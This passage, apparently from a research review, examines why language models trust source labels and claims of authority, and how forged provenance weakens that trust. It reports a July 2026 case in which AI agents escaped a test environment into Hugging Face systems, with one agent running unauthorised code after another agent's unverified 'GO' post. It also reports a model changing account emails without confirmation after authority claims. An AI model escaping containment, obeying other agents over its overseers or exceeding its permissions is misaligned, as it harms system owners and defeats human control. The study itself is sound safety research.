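The preceding sections asked what models learn from predicting text, but nearly all of these tests used models that had also been through instruction training. Schuster and colleagues tested only such models. Guan made no comparison with base models, which have only been pretrained, and offers two explanations for how his six models sorted spiritual and scientific claims. The models may have learned the pattern from writing about religion and science, or developers may have trained them to treat faith with respect. The six models come from five developers, so no single company's choices explain the pattern, but the developers may have made similar choices.

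Other researchers put more of the blame on later training. Robinson and colleagues suspect that models learn naive trust when human raters reward them for satisfying requests. *Trust, but Don't Verify* reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models better at recognising a sensible method but did not teach them to check numbers. The paper traces the original weakness to pretraining, where analytical language is a fairly good sign of quality and published statistics are nearly always consistent, so models get little practice at spotting impossible ones.

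The test by Schuster and colleagues would be easy to run on base models because it needs only the probabilities of two answers, not a conversation. If a base model also ranked government agencies above social media users, the ranking would have to come from pretraining. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, since base models often handle multiple-choice questions badly for other reasons.

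### Labels that anyone can write

Every test in this section takes the source's name as given. In practice, the name is just text in the prompt, and whoever wrote the claim could also have written the name. Kawada and Kellis distinguish claimed provenance, an assertion about where a message came from, from authenticated provenance, which something outside the message has confirmed. They found that a label can change how far a model follows an answer even when the answer is equally plausible to the model.

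Even a small share of forgeries can make a label much less informative. Suppose genuine notices from a health agency are right 95% of the time on yes/no questions, and a listener thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true. A notice affirming the claim should raise her estimate to 83%. Now suppose one notice in ten is a forgery, written to mislead and right only 5% of the time. Notices with the agency's label are then right 86% of the time overall, and the same notice should raise her estimate to only 61%. If half the notices are forged, the label carries no information. A model that follows a label because it was reliable in the training text cannot detect that the share of forgeries has since changed.

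Robinson and colleagues describe a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had written in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on the agents' shared message board. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code, although any agent could have posted the message.

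Models do better when a separate channel confirms who is speaking. In a second study, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents, who could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the models never made the change without that confirmation, in 960 conversations each, although some of the five had readily abandoned correct answers in the first study. The smallest Ministral model made the change without confirmation in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. Users could claim authority, cite a source, or insist, but none forged the system message.
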